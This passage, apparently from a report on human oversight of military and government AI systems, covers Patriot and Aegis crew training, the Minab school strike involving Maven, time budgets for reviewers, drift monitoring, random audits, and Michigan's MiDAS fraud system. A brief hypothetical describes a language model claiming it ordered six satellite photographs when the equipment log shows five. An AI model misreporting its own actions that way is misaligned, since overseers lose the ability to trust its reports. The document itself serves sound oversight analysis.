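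Accounts of who decided to fire differ. Hawley and ARI both say the battery was in automatic mode, so readying the launchers triggered the shot. Brookings cites a 2019 Center for Naval Analyses report, which says an operator approved the system's recommendation "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". Accounts of the Tornado case also differ. Breaking Defense says Patriots were in automatic mode at the time, while Kahn and colleagues say that in some of the incidents a person confirmed a wrong identification in semi-automatic mode.

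If an operator approved the shot, he needed practice in questioning recommendations. If the launchers fired automatically, the director needed to be taught what his order would do, and more scepticism about the target might not have helped him.

### What the Patriot crews had practised

An Army board of inquiry criticised the crews' training for emphasising "rote drills" over critical thinking. According to Hawley, a crew could qualify for operational duty by carrying out set procedures correctly. Such exercises teach people to work quickly when the system is right but don't require them to judge whether it is wrong. Kahn and colleagues quote a description of crews biased towards "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question".

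The crews' training also did not match conditions in Iraq, where friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles. An Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) said that tactical control officers had trained mainly for ballistic missiles over the previous 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied".

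Hawley concludes that a crew without adequate training turns a supervised system into "a de facto fully automated system". A person who can't tell good recommendations from bad ones may have the authority to reject one but will have no reason to do so. In his view, crews need long, hands-on practice with "tough cases" to learn when to trust the system and when to look more closely.

The 2003 accidents support his claim that the training was poor, but they don't establish how much difference better training would have made. The Tornado's missing identification signal and the battery's missing communications equipment would have hindered an expert crew too. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, also found fault with the Patriot's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software.

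Hawley doubts that training can fully solve the problem. He says he no longer knows what "adequately trained" means for someone who supervises a nearly autonomous weapon, because people are bad at staying alert while nothing happens. In 2004 the general in charge of the Army's air defence school asked how to prepare crews for "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Simulators can help crews prepare for the panic, but Hawley warns that routine sessions don't always develop the skills for extreme situations, when operators most need to intervene.

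### The Navy's approach to Aegis

Kahn and colleagues compare the Patriot with Aegis, the US Navy's air-defence system. Both can track an aircraft or missile, identify it and fire without human input, but the two services taught their crews to use this automation differently.

| | Patriot (Army) | Aegis (Navy) |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic functions | One automatic engagement mode, mostly all-or-nothing in Hawley's account | Separate rules for identifying and engaging targets, which the crew can activate individually |
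| Guidance | Automatic engagement as the default, in a 2002 document | A preference for decisions by people |
| Training | Quick, correct execution of drills | Warnings that equipment may fail, and continual study |
| Fatal error | Two allied aircraft in 2003 | An Iranian airliner in 1988 |

Several qualified sailors help to identify a target on an Aegis ship, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual states that if a contact does not respond, the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft may be malfunctioning, and that the crew should send aircraft to look at the contact. This is much closer to teaching a particular failure than anything in the descriptions of Patriot training, because it gives the crew a condition, a possible fault and something to do about it.

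According to the manual, if time is short and there is still no correct response, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A Navy crew following that instruction could also have fired at the Tornado, whose signal never reached the Patriot battery. Knowing that equipment can fail protects an aircraft only if the crew has the time and means to check the aircraft's identity some other way.

Aegis crews have made fatal errors too. The crew of the USS Vincennes shot down the airliner even though the ship's system held correct data. Kahn and colleagues take this as evidence that people trained to be sceptical of a system can still misread it under extreme stress. But the manual they quote appeared three years after the accident, so it isn't evidence of what the Vincennes crew had learned. It may reflect changes the Navy made because of the accident.

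The comparison can't establish that the Navy's approach is safer. Kahn and colleagues don't report how many engagements each system handled or how often its crews caught an error. The systems also differ in automation design as well as training. If Aegis crews intervene more effectively, one reason may be that they can automate a single step in a limited area, whereas Hawley says Patriot crews had few points at which they could influence an automatic engagement.

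### After the shootdowns

The Army later changed its rules and its training. According to an Army manual that Brookings describes, crews may now fire at aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, but they typically engage ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles in automatic mode. In 2003 the Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, so the same error could bypass the new rule. The crew would still have to notice that the classification was wrong.

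Training now includes incidents like those of 2003 and teaches crews how to question the system's classifications. Hawley says the most important change is perhaps the acceptance that the system can be wrong. But he adds that the Army had not made the training much longer and still routinely moved people to new posts before they became proficient. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, also found training inadequate for complex engagements when it assessed a Patriot software upgrade in 2013. These judgements are about ten years old, and the training may have improved since.

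Hawley also reports that errors like those of 2003 still occurred when the Army tested new Patriot software, particularly when events departed from the script and crews faced situations they had never seen or trained for. Training on known failures may therefore do little to help operators recognise failures that nobody has described yet. Some of the truck analysts' practice sessions should include faults that no guideline mentions, such as a photograph with the wrong date or a box drawn in the wrong place. The instructor should judge the analysts on whether they question the output and check it, even if they can't say what has gone wrong.

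## Checking a single output during use

Suppose the detector draws three boxes at the farm by the crossroads, and the language model's daily summary includes the claim that a supply unit moved there overnight. An analyst checking this claim before reporting it should start with the date of the photograph. If the photograph is a month old, she can stop checking, because it cannot show an overnight move whether the boxes surround trucks or containers.

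### Inputs and operating conditions

Checking the inputs means asking how old the data are, whether they show the right place, and whether all of them arrived. This catches a stale photograph or a missing northern sector. It misses a photograph that has the wrong date in the archive, and it can't show whether the boxes on a good photograph are right. The check takes about ten seconds if the display gives the photograph's age and how many photographs loaded, but it may take ten minutes if the analyst has to search the archive.

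Records about buildings often carry several dates, and the one that matters is the date somebody collected the evidence. A "last reviewed" date can be falsely reassuring. It may be much newer than the evidence, because a reviewer can open an entry and change nothing, as several did with the school in Minab.

Next, the analyst compares the photograph with the operating conditions and failure patterns on the handover page. This also takes about ten seconds if the conditions are visible, such as snow or a container yard. The comparison misses ordinary errors and any condition that nobody thought to list, but it can still make a large difference. Military Times cites Pentagon data published in 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time overall but less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather. Human analysts were correct 84% of the time. The figures are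 old, but an analyst who had known them and noticed fog would have searched the photograph herself.

### What the analyst already knows

The analyst can then ask whether the output fits what she knows about the area. She remembers that the farm stores containers. A colleague may know that the only bridge to the farm collapsed last week, so no supply unit could have driven there. This check can catch failures that nobody has described, because it doesn't depend on a list of known ones. It misses errors that look plausible, and it can mislead an analyst whose expectations are wrong, like the crew of the Vincennes, who expected an attack. The check takes about half a minute for someone who knows the area, but a newcomer may not be able to do it at all.

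Her knowledge also has to come from outside the system. If she believes there is a supply unit nearby because she read it in yesterday's summary, today's summary will seem to fit, although the model may have made the same mistake twice.

### A source that does not share the same data

If a report could lead to a strike, the analyst needs a second source, such as a drone flight over the farm. A second source can reveal a misread photograph or a wrong database entry. The check misses errors that both sources share, such as mistaking a decoy for a truck in both satellite and drone images. It might take 15 minutes if another unit already has a picture, and hours if somebody has to take one.

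Two tools that draw on the same database can't be used to confirm each other's outputs. Suppose a database labels 2,000 buildings as military and 100 of the labels are wrong. An analyst compares every label with a second source, which is right about a building 90% of the time when it uses its own evidence. The table shows how much the comparison helps her if the second source always copies the database, copies it half the time, or never copies it.

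| Second source | Labels it agrees with | Wrong labels among them | Share wrong | Disagreements to investigate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always copies the database | 2,000 | 100 | 5.0% | 0 |
| Copies it half the time | 1,860 | 55 | 3.0% | 140 |
| Never copies it | 1,720 | 10 | 0.6% | 280 |

The copying tool agrees with all 100 wrong labels, so she learns nothing new from its agreement. The independent source agrees with only 10 of them, but it gives her 280 disagreements to investigate, and in 190 of those the database was right. An organisation under time pressure may therefore prefer the copying tool, because it never produces a disagreement to investigate.

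A screen that combines many feeds makes this harder to see. The Maven Smart System drew on 179 data sources at US Central Command (Centcom) in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. That figure doesn't show how many of the sources had recent evidence about any particular building. For each source, an operator can ask whether it would look different if the building had changed use, as a new photograph would but a map label copied from the database would not.

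### Asking again

The analyst can also ask the language model the same question again, or reword it. If one summary mentions a supply unit and the next mentions an engineering unit instead, at least one is wrong. She should compare the facts and ignore the wording, which normally varies. Repeating the question can expose invented details, but it misses any error in the inputs, since every new answer will rely on the same month-old photograph. It also misses an invented detail if the model repeats it each time.

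Running the same input again takes about a minute, less than a drone flight, but this check belongs at the end because a consistent answer is weak evidence that the output is correct. If the truck detector draws different boxes on the same photograph, that suggests a fault, but a faulty detector may also draw the same wrong boxes each time.

### Comparing the log with the system's own account

Some systems act as well as advise. In *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, Rozouvan reports for the defence publisher Janes that users can automate parts of the software behind Maven to the point where a person approves a target and the system connects the sensor to the weapon. The operator of such a system has to check both its recommendations and its actions.

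Suppose the integrator lets the language model order new satellite photographs. The analyst asks for six sectors, and the model reports that it has ordered all six. The satellite operator's log shows five orders, one of them for the wrong sector. Comparing the report with the log catches reported actions that never happened, actions nobody requested, and actions aimed at the wrong place. The comparison misses a bad order that both records describe accurately, and anything the system did through a channel the log doesn't cover.

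The log has to come from the equipment that carried out the action. If the language model writes the log, the analyst is comparing two generated reports. The comparison takes about a minute if the display puts the orders and the model's account side by side, and perhaps an hour if she has to read the raw log. Comparing them can limit the damage from a mistaken photograph order, but it can't recall a missile, so a weapon's operator depends much more on the checks before approval.

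### How the school in Minab became a target

In 2013 the building that became the Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood in the same compound as a Revolutionary Guard naval base. By 2016 satellite images showed a fence between the two and a separate school entrance, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. The Los Angeles Times reports that a 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings. The school had a website and was active on social media.

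At least two tools for commenting on imagery, including the one that held the analyst's 2019 remark, have historically had no link to the targeting database, according to the Los Angeles Times. The newspaper also cites a New York Times report that the analyst told one other person that the building looked like a school.

The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual data entry. Its planned replacement is years late. Under a Pentagon targeting doctrine revised in April 2026, MIDB is still the authoritative source for both target lists and no-strike lists, which name places that forces must not attack. A reviewer who looked for the school on the no-strike list would therefore have been consulting the same database that held the mistake.

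In late February, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening assault. Staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days, according to The New Indian Express, which cites Bloomberg. Analysts could not update every record in time. They prioritised mobile and more threatening sites over fixed ones like the school, according to Aydogan, who cites CNN.

Staff entered the site into Maven as a Guard facility, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Preparing lists of proposed targets had taken hours in earlier conflicts, but with Maven much of the work took several minutes. Further reviews normally involve intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders, and confidence in the site's classification reportedly stayed high throughout. Some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag stale intelligence, though the officials who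 described this expectation did not know the reason for it.

Centcom had also cut its civilian-harm team from ten people to one. Nobody from the team reviewed the site, partly because commanders had decided not to involve the team in planning. Such reviews had become routine, though they were not compulsory.

Airwars (2026), which records civilian deaths in war, counts at least 157 people killed in the strike.

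Most of this account comes from unnamed officials, because the Pentagon has not released its investigation. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) says NPR confirmed that a preliminary inquiry found the United States responsible. The investigating officer submitted a report to Centcom in April. Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that by early July nobody had ordered the detailed intelligence review that almost always follows a noteworthy strike. One US official told Cohen that the investigation was meant to replace that review, and that the report needed more work because the failures went back years.

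In October, Pentagon officials planned to hold the report on the Iran school strike until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), from the Russian news site 72news.ru, drew on The Atlantic's reporting on 22 November and described the causes of the strike as still undisclosed.

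### Which check would have exposed the error

| Check | What it could have shown at Minab | What reportedly happened |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Much of the intelligence was over ten years old | The targeting platform displayed alerts, and commanders went ahead |
| Operating conditions | Maven was not responsible for finding stale intelligence, if Palantir is right | Some staff expected it to do so |
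| Existing knowledge | Somebody had already noticed that the building had changed | The remark never reached commanders |
| Independent source | The site was a school, according to its website and recent images | No account describes a reviewer who looked |
| Repeated query | Nothing, because the database would have returned the same label | Not reported |

Comparing the label with a source outside the database would have revealed that the site was a school. Checking the age of the intelligence would not have, though it could have kept the site off the list. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) writes for Semafor that an internet search could have prevented the disaster, and that Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. This is easier to say in hindsight, because a reviewer with 1,000 targets would not have known which one to search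 for, although the alerts would have helped narrow the search.

A new photograph may not have been necessary. The New York Times reported that targeting officials used imagery seven years out of date, which would date it to about 2019, after the walls and play markings had appeared. Somebody would still have had to look at it closely without assuming that the label was right, which is hard after several colleagues have accepted the label. Reviewers who all start from the same database entry are not independent of each other, and the same is true of two tools that share an entry.

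The Defense Intelligence Agency is responsible for MIDB, so its staff had the job of keeping the entry up to date. Under the doctrine, commanders decide which targets to strike and must distinguish military sites from civilian ones. *Ударът по училище в Иран със стотици убити деца*, a Bulgarian article relaying CNN's reporting, says a senior officer had to approve adding a target with outdated intelligence to the strike list. On that account, somebody had a clear duty to deal with the alerts, but two of CNN's sources said commanders overrode them for "expediency".

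There is less evidence that anyone had to consult an independent source. The doctrine includes an optional step, "target vetting", in which officials examine new imagery and any disagreements about what a target is. One former senior intelligence official said skipping it for the first day of a campaign would be "unthinkable". The Los Angeles Times reports that Centcom did vet targets before the war, but the school stayed on the list.

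Other forces might have had different information, but two Israeli officials told The Washington Post (2026) that the strike was not discussed with Israel's military beforehand. Human Rights Watch (2026) notes that in recent years American forces had consulted multiple intelligence sources, taken advice on the civilian environment and confirmed that a target was lawful before approving a strike. The officials who described the investigation were unsure whether a review by the civilian-harm team would have raised questions. United Nations investigators were harsher, concluding that the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence".

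### People, software and later changes to Maven

Semafor's sources, who included former military officials, blamed the people who gather intelligence and build target lists. Albergotti published their view on 18 March, when the Pentagon's investigation was just beginning. Officials involved in that investigation later named overreliance on AI as another cause. The two explanations are largely compatible, since people left the wrong entry in the database and Maven then helped others process it quickly.

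Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because it can examine far more information than people can. He describes software that compares satellite images for changes. Reviewers could have requested this if they had noticed an anomaly in the day or two before the strike, but it is unclear whether anyone did. His argument is plausible for that kind of software, but he cites no test of it on images of Minab, and someone would first have had to doubt the target. He also compares military AI to self-driving cars, which he says have fewer fatal accidents than human drivers. However, Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, found no evidence that early military AI reduced civilian harm in Somalia.

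Palantir denies that its software was at fault. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that after the strike the company still gave Maven new functions to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies or reasons to reject it. The person said these functions had already caught some anomalies, but there are no public figures on how many errors they catch or miss.

How much the functions help will depend on which data they can access. If they have only the MIDB record, they might flag its age but could not detect the school. That would require the 2019 remark, recent imagery or a public map. Some targeting experts suggest automated comparison with sites such as Google Maps, and the Pentagon has begun an AI project along these lines.

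Staff who once had no good reason to expect a warning from Maven may now have a reason, and may check less themselves. The entry on what the system does not check therefore needs rewriting whenever a warning function is added. Many new users will need that information. Terrill (2026) reports in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* that every Marine Corps command has been able to get Maven accounts since an agreement of 1 October. Only selected units had access before then.

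### How many minutes each output gets

A rule that a person must review every output means little unless it specifies how much time the person has for each one. Someone who reviews r outputs an hour has 60/r minutes for each.

Suppose two analysts work an eight-hour night shift and each spend half of it checking boxes, for a total of 480 minutes. The quick checks of inputs, conditions and existing knowledge take about a minute per box, and consulting an independent source takes another 15. If they do the quick checks on all N boxes, they have time to consult an independent source for (480 − N)/15 of them.

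| Boxes per shift | Boxes per person per hour of checking | Minutes per box | Boxes that can also get an independent source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10 | 6 | 26 |
| 200 | 25 | 2.4 | 18 |
| 400 | 50 | 1.2 | 5 |
| 480 | 60 | 1 | 0 |
| 800 | 100 | 0.6 | 0 |

At 80 boxes, the analysts can consult an independent source for about a third of them, and should choose those most likely to lead to a strike. At 480, the quick checks take up all the analysts' time. At 800, they can't finish even the quick checks, though a form might still record that a person reviewed every box. The headquarters could add analysts, raise the detector's threshold, or accept that some boxes will be left out of reports because nobody has checked them.

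The American campaign in Iran involved many more targets, with US forces striking more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 in the first 96. According to Albergotti, human reviewers would have rechecked the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. The number of reviewers is not public, but CSIS cites an assessment of earlier exercises in which about 20 people using Maven performed as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war.

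If 20 people in 12-hour shifts had to recheck 1,000 targets, 10 would be on duty at any time. They would have 240 to 480 working hours, or about 14 to 29 minutes per target. If five specialists split that time, each would have roughly three to six minutes. A staff of 2,000 on the same shifts would have 24 to 48 working hours per target. These figures are illustrations, because Centcom may have used many more people than the exercise did. The exercises also compared the cells' performance, and CSIS gives no figures on how many bad targets either cell caught.

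Supporters of Maven argue that the software gives analysts more time to think. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first led Project Maven, said his people used to spend about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. On those figures, an hour's work on a target included less than two minutes of analysis. If software did all the collecting and people handled ten times as many targets, they would have six minutes to analyse each, more than three times as long as before.

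That advantage disappears if the number of targets grows fast enough. CSIS reports an anonymous official's claim that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. If the two gains multiply and commanders use all the extra speed to strike more targets, analysts would have 72 seconds for each target, less than they had without the software. So whether faster software leads to better checking depends on how commanders use the time it saves.

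Some checks also can't be sped up by adding people. In 2017 American intelligence staff began updating several thousand outdated target records for North Korea, and the most important ones took more than a year. Nobody could have done the same for Iran in a few days. Before a crisis, the deployer has to decide what happens to an output when a check is unfinished, who may waive the check, and whether that person must record the reason.

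## Monitoring many outputs for failures no single case shows

An analyst who checks each box carefully can catch a container or an old photograph, but she can't tell from any one box that the detector has started making more errors. An error caused by drift looks just like the errors she already expects.

Suppose the detector draws 200 boxes a day, of which 20 are normally false, and one day 26 are false. Chance would produce 26 or more on about one day in ten, so that day is weak evidence of a fault. If the average stays at 26 for 30 days, the total is 780 instead of 600, which chance would almost never produce. Each of the six analysts sees only some of the false boxes, so somebody has to add them up.

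Totals can also reveal a shared cause. If 12 false boxes in a month all come from one satellite's photographs, the problem is probably in that satellite's images. An analyst who rejected only two of the boxes would have no reason to suspect this.

Failures like these may be common. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) examined 36 publicly documented AI incidents and classed 53% as silent, meaning that people discovered them only weeks to months later, through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. The percentage is a rough guide at best, since nobody can count failures that never came to light. Bajaj also distinguishes failures that no available measurement could detect from those that an available measurement could have detected if someone had set it up. In several of her categories, including drift, most failures were detectable.

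A headquarters can monitor the photographs going in, the boxes coming out, a sample of boxes that somebody checks thoroughly, and how people respond to the outputs.

### Changes in inputs

The population stability index (PSI) measures how far the mix of inputs has moved from the mix in testing. Banks use it to check whether loan applicants still resemble the people on whom they built a credit-scoring model. For photographs sorted into categories, the formula is:

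PSI = Σ (f − t) × ln(f / t)

Here t is a category's share of the test photographs, f is its share of the photographs in the field, and ln is the natural logarithm.

| Time of day | Test share (t) | Field share (f) | f − t | ln(f / t) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 70% | 40% | −0.30 | −0.560 | 0.168 |
| Dusk | 20% | 30% | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| Night | 10% | 30% | 0.20 | 1.099 | 0.220 |
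| Total | 100% | 100% | | | 0.43 |

By a common rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 means little has changed, and one above 0.25 should be investigated. The detector's index is 0.43, well above that threshold, and about half of that comes from the tripled share of night photographs.

The index does not show whether accuracy has fallen, because it would be the same for two detectors that the new mix affects differently. If 90% of a detector's boxes are right at any hour, its accuracy stays at 90%. If 95% are right by day, 85% at dusk and 65% at night, its accuracy falls from 90% to 83%, assuming each photograph produces the same number of boxes. Pan and colleagues argue that test evidence is valid only while conditions stay materially unchanged, so the headquarters should respond to the 0.43 by asking for new tests, starting with night photographs.

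A low index can also be falsely reassuring. If the enemy switches to a new model of truck and the mix of day and night photographs stays the same, the index stays at zero while the detector misses more trucks. The index also doesn't reflect snow unless somebody sorts the photographs by ground cover too. If the test set contained no snow, the formula would divide by zero, but operators can tell without an index that snow is outside the operating conditions.

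Small samples cause false alarms. With ten equally common categories and 50 photographs a week, chance alone would push the index above 0.25 in roughly one week in five. The headquarters could use fewer categories or wait until it has more photographs.

### Changes in outputs

The number of boxes is easy to count but means little without the number of photographs. Pan and colleagues note that, in general, counts cannot be converted to rates unless somebody records exposure, which for this detector is the number of photographs it examined. A fall from 200 boxes to 150 is unremarkable if the archive supplied a quarter fewer photographs.

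Suppose the number of photographs is steady and the detector averages 200 boxes a day, with chance variation giving a standard deviation of about 14. The enemy then starts using different lorries, and the average falls to 186. An alarm set for daily counts below 158 would take well over a month, on average, to go off.

A running total detects the change faster. Each day the headquarters adds the shortfall below 193 boxes to the total, or subtracts any excess, without letting the total fall below zero. After the change of lorry, the total grows by about 7 a day, so an alarm set at 70 goes off after about ten days. If nothing had changed, either alarm would go off less than once a year on average. In practice, trucks travel in convoys, which makes the counts more variable, so both alarms would need wider limits.

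Fewer boxes might also mean that the trucks have left. Confidence scores can help to distinguish this from a detector that has trouble recognising the new truck. If trucks have left, there should be fewer boxes at every score. If the new truck is unlike those in the detector's training data, boxes that once scored 90% may now score 55%, so the display will hide more boxes and show fewer. The integrator has to record the hidden boxes to see this.

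Generated text needs other measures besides accuracy. Bajaj cites a study in which a system's accuracy stayed between 86% and 88% over five evaluations while the variety of its outputs fell by a factor of 6.5. The daily truck summary could similarly start giving every sector the same sentence about no significant movement. On quiet days that sentence would be true, so an accuracy score would not show that the model had stopped responding to the photographs.

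### Auditing a random sample

Changes in inputs and outputs can be signs of failure, but they don't measure the error rate. To measure it, someone has to check a random sample of outputs against evidence from outside the system. An audit that compared target records with the database they came from would have missed the error about the school in Minab, because the database contained the same error.

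Suppose the headquarters audits 300 outputs and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the headquarters can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. For error-free samples of other sizes, dividing 3 by the number of outputs gives the approximate upper limit at the same confidence level. With 60 outputs the limit is about 5%, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

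One in ten of the truck detector's boxes is false, so an audit of 300 should find about 30 false ones. That result would be consistent with a true rate of roughly 7% to 14%. Chance would be unlikely to explain a count of 45. Checking each box, including against an independent source, would take 16 minutes, so the audit would take 80 hours, or all the checking time in ten night shifts. The headquarters could spread the work over three months.

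A low overall error rate can hide a high error rate in one category. If an audit finds no errors in 300 outputs, but only 15 of them came from night photographs, the error rate at night could still be as high as 18%. Auditors should draw extra samples from conditions that are rare but risky.

Auditing the detector's boxes also doesn't reveal the trucks it missed. Sampling photographs without boxes may not reveal them either, because where trucks are rare, a sample of 300 such photographs will probably contain no trucks. It is more efficient to take trucks that patrols or drones have already found and check what share of them the detector boxed.

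### Overrides, complaints and appeals

The software can record every box that an analyst rejects, so override rates are easy to collect, but they are hard to interpret without an audit. Suppose rejections fall from 10% of boxes to 4%. The detector may have improved, or the analysts may have stopped looking closely. If an audit finds that 10% of the detector's boxes are still false, analysts are accepting at least six in every ten false boxes.

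Differences between analysts' rejection rates are also informative. If one analyst rejects 2% of boxes and another 15% on similar photographs, they are applying different standards, and headquarters should find out whose standard is better before blaming the detector.

Complaints and appeals come from the people a system affects, who often know things the operator doesn't. But people can complain only if they know about the decision, understand the reason for it and have time to respond. Few complaints may mean that the system makes few errors, or that the people it harms cannot reach anyone.

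### Michigan's unemployment-fraud system

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) was a $47 million rule-based computer system that handled unemployment benefits. From October 2013 to August 2015, it flagged cases for staff and also issued findings of fraud that no person had reviewed. According to Justia's summary of a federal appeal, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), failing to return a questionnaire or giving certain multiple-choice answers led to a finding of fraud.

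Another rule averaged a person's wages over a quarter. Someone who earned $6,500 in six weeks and then lost her job would appear to have earned $500 in each of 13 weeks, including the weeks for which she claimed benefits. Penalties could reach four times the original amount. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, one claimant, Khadija Cole, first learned of the accusation from a letter demanding a $29,000 penalty, which arrived a year after she had received benefits.

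The best-known error rate, 93%, comes from a partial review. Of the 53,633 cases the system had flagged as fraud, the state reviewed 22,427 and found that 20,965 of those were not fraudulent, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The review concentrated on cases the computer had decided alone, so the rate does not apply to all 53,633.

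In August 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency published a fuller count in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*. The fraud allegations of the period involved 49,910 people, some in more than one case. The table covers the cases that nobody had appealed.

| Who decided | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
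| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | 70% |

A reversal can still leave a person owing money. The agency says that in most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. Even so, the state refunded more than $20.8 million and, according to Michigan Public (2017), dropped criminal charges against 186 people.

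Investigators did better than the computer alone, but still got 44% of their cases wrong. They may have received different kinds of cases, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much they helped. They erred partly because they worked from the same averaged wages. In an earlier batch of cases with staff involvement, averaging accounted for 72% of the reversals, according to the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The federal labour department later disallowed the practice.

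### What Michigan could have noticed earlier

The first signal was a sharp rise in fraud findings as soon as MiDAS started, according to the claimants in a lawsuit described by Courthouse News. Officials could have read the rise as success in catching cheats, and so could anyone watching the agency's contingent fund, made up mostly of fraud fines. The fund grew from $3.1 million in 2011 to $155 million, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database, though part of that growth may have come before MiDAS.

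The inputs were a problem too. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, relaying the Detroit Free Press, describes records that point to a major fault in importing data, so the system often accused people without all the information it needed. A daily count of missing fields might have exposed this.

Appeal results were the clearest warning. Judges upheld only 8% of fraud findings and reversed, dismissed, modified or sent back the rest, according to a state audit described in FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency’s computer failed* (2016). In appeals that did not involve fraud, judges sided with the agency 21% of the time. The backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015. The audit came out in February 2016, after the automatic decisions had stopped, but the agency was a party to the appeals and would have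 known the results as they came in.

The agency had some reason to consider those results unrepresentative, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Reviewers later reversed 70% of the cases without appeals, a lower share than the judges did. But the small number of appeals didn't show that the system was working. Only about 7% of the fraud cases went through appeals, and a second audit found that in 2014 the agency had failed to notify people properly, which prevented them from appealing in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

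A small random audit would have settled the question. Because 85% of the computer's findings were wrong, a random sample of ten cases would have included at least five wrong ones more than 99% of the time.

In 2023 a federal appeals court ruled for two agency supervisors because the four remaining claimants suing them had not shown that the procedures they challenged broke clearly established law (Sutton, 2023, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute*). That legal question is separate from whether the agency monitored its software adequately.

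### When the truth arrives late or never

Michigan could have checked an accusation by telephoning an employer, but many outputs take longer to check. Suppose patrols and drones check every box, but can take up to two months to reach each one. So far, they have found that 10% of January's boxes and 2% of last week's are false. Most of last week's boxes have not been checked yet, so the lower figure does not show that the detector has improved.

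A fair comparison uses boxes of the same age, for example by measuring the share of each month's boxes that proved false within 30 days. This requires the integrator to store each output with its photograph, its date and the version of the detector that produced it. Until those results are in, changes in inputs and outputs serve as early warnings.

The headquarters doesn't send drones to boxes that an analyst has rejected, so it doesn't learn whether she was right. It can reserve a few drone flights a month for randomly chosen boxes, including rejected ones. It can also run the detector every week on new photographs of its own army's depots, where it has a record of every truck. Its own trucks may be easier to recognise than the enemy's, but a fall in accuracy there would still be worth investigating. Agreement between two people who judge the same photographs independently is weaker evidence,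 because they may both be wrong.

### American strikes in Somalia

Outsiders can sometimes count outcomes that the deployer does not publish. In November 2026 Airwars and The Intercept published an analysis of American strikes in Somalia. According to the journalist Katrina Manson, US special forces began using Maven's image recognition there in December 2017. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) compares the two years before that date with the two years after. The counts below are from *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of that article.

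| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths tripled mainly because there were 2.4 times as many strikes. Deaths per strike rose by about a third. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but this could be chance. With so few strikes, a difference of that size would appear about one time in four even if the underlying risk had not changed. However, per-strike figures may hide part of Maven's effect, because it was meant partly to find more targets and so may have contributed to the increase in strikes.

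The rules for strikes changed at almost the same time. The Intercept (2019) reported that in March 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia as "areas of active hostilities", which lifted a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Donald Bolduc, a retired general who had commanded special operations in Africa, said the change led to strikes that would not have happened before. Officers lower in the chain of command could now also approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more.

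The looser rules applied for about nine months of the "before" period, so the comparison does not separate their effect from Maven's. Splitting the strikes at March 2017 as well as at December would help a little. If harm rose in March and did not rise again in December, the rules would be the likelier cause. But there may be too few strikes in those nine months to tell.

The data are also incomplete. Airwars draws on official statements, local and international news, photographs and social media, according to The Intercept (2020). More local reporting could therefore raise its count even if the strikes did not change. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007, while US forces have confirmed five.

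Most importantly, the military has not disclosed which strikes used Maven. According to the article, it is "nigh impossible" for outsiders to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. Shabibi is fair in making the narrower claim that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, but the figures are also too weak to show that it increased harm.

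Palantir replied that its technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but gave no figures on Somalia. According to Bot Mutiny, the article contains no response from the Pentagon. Outside monitoring has since become harder. DeCamp (2026) reports in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* that US Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025.

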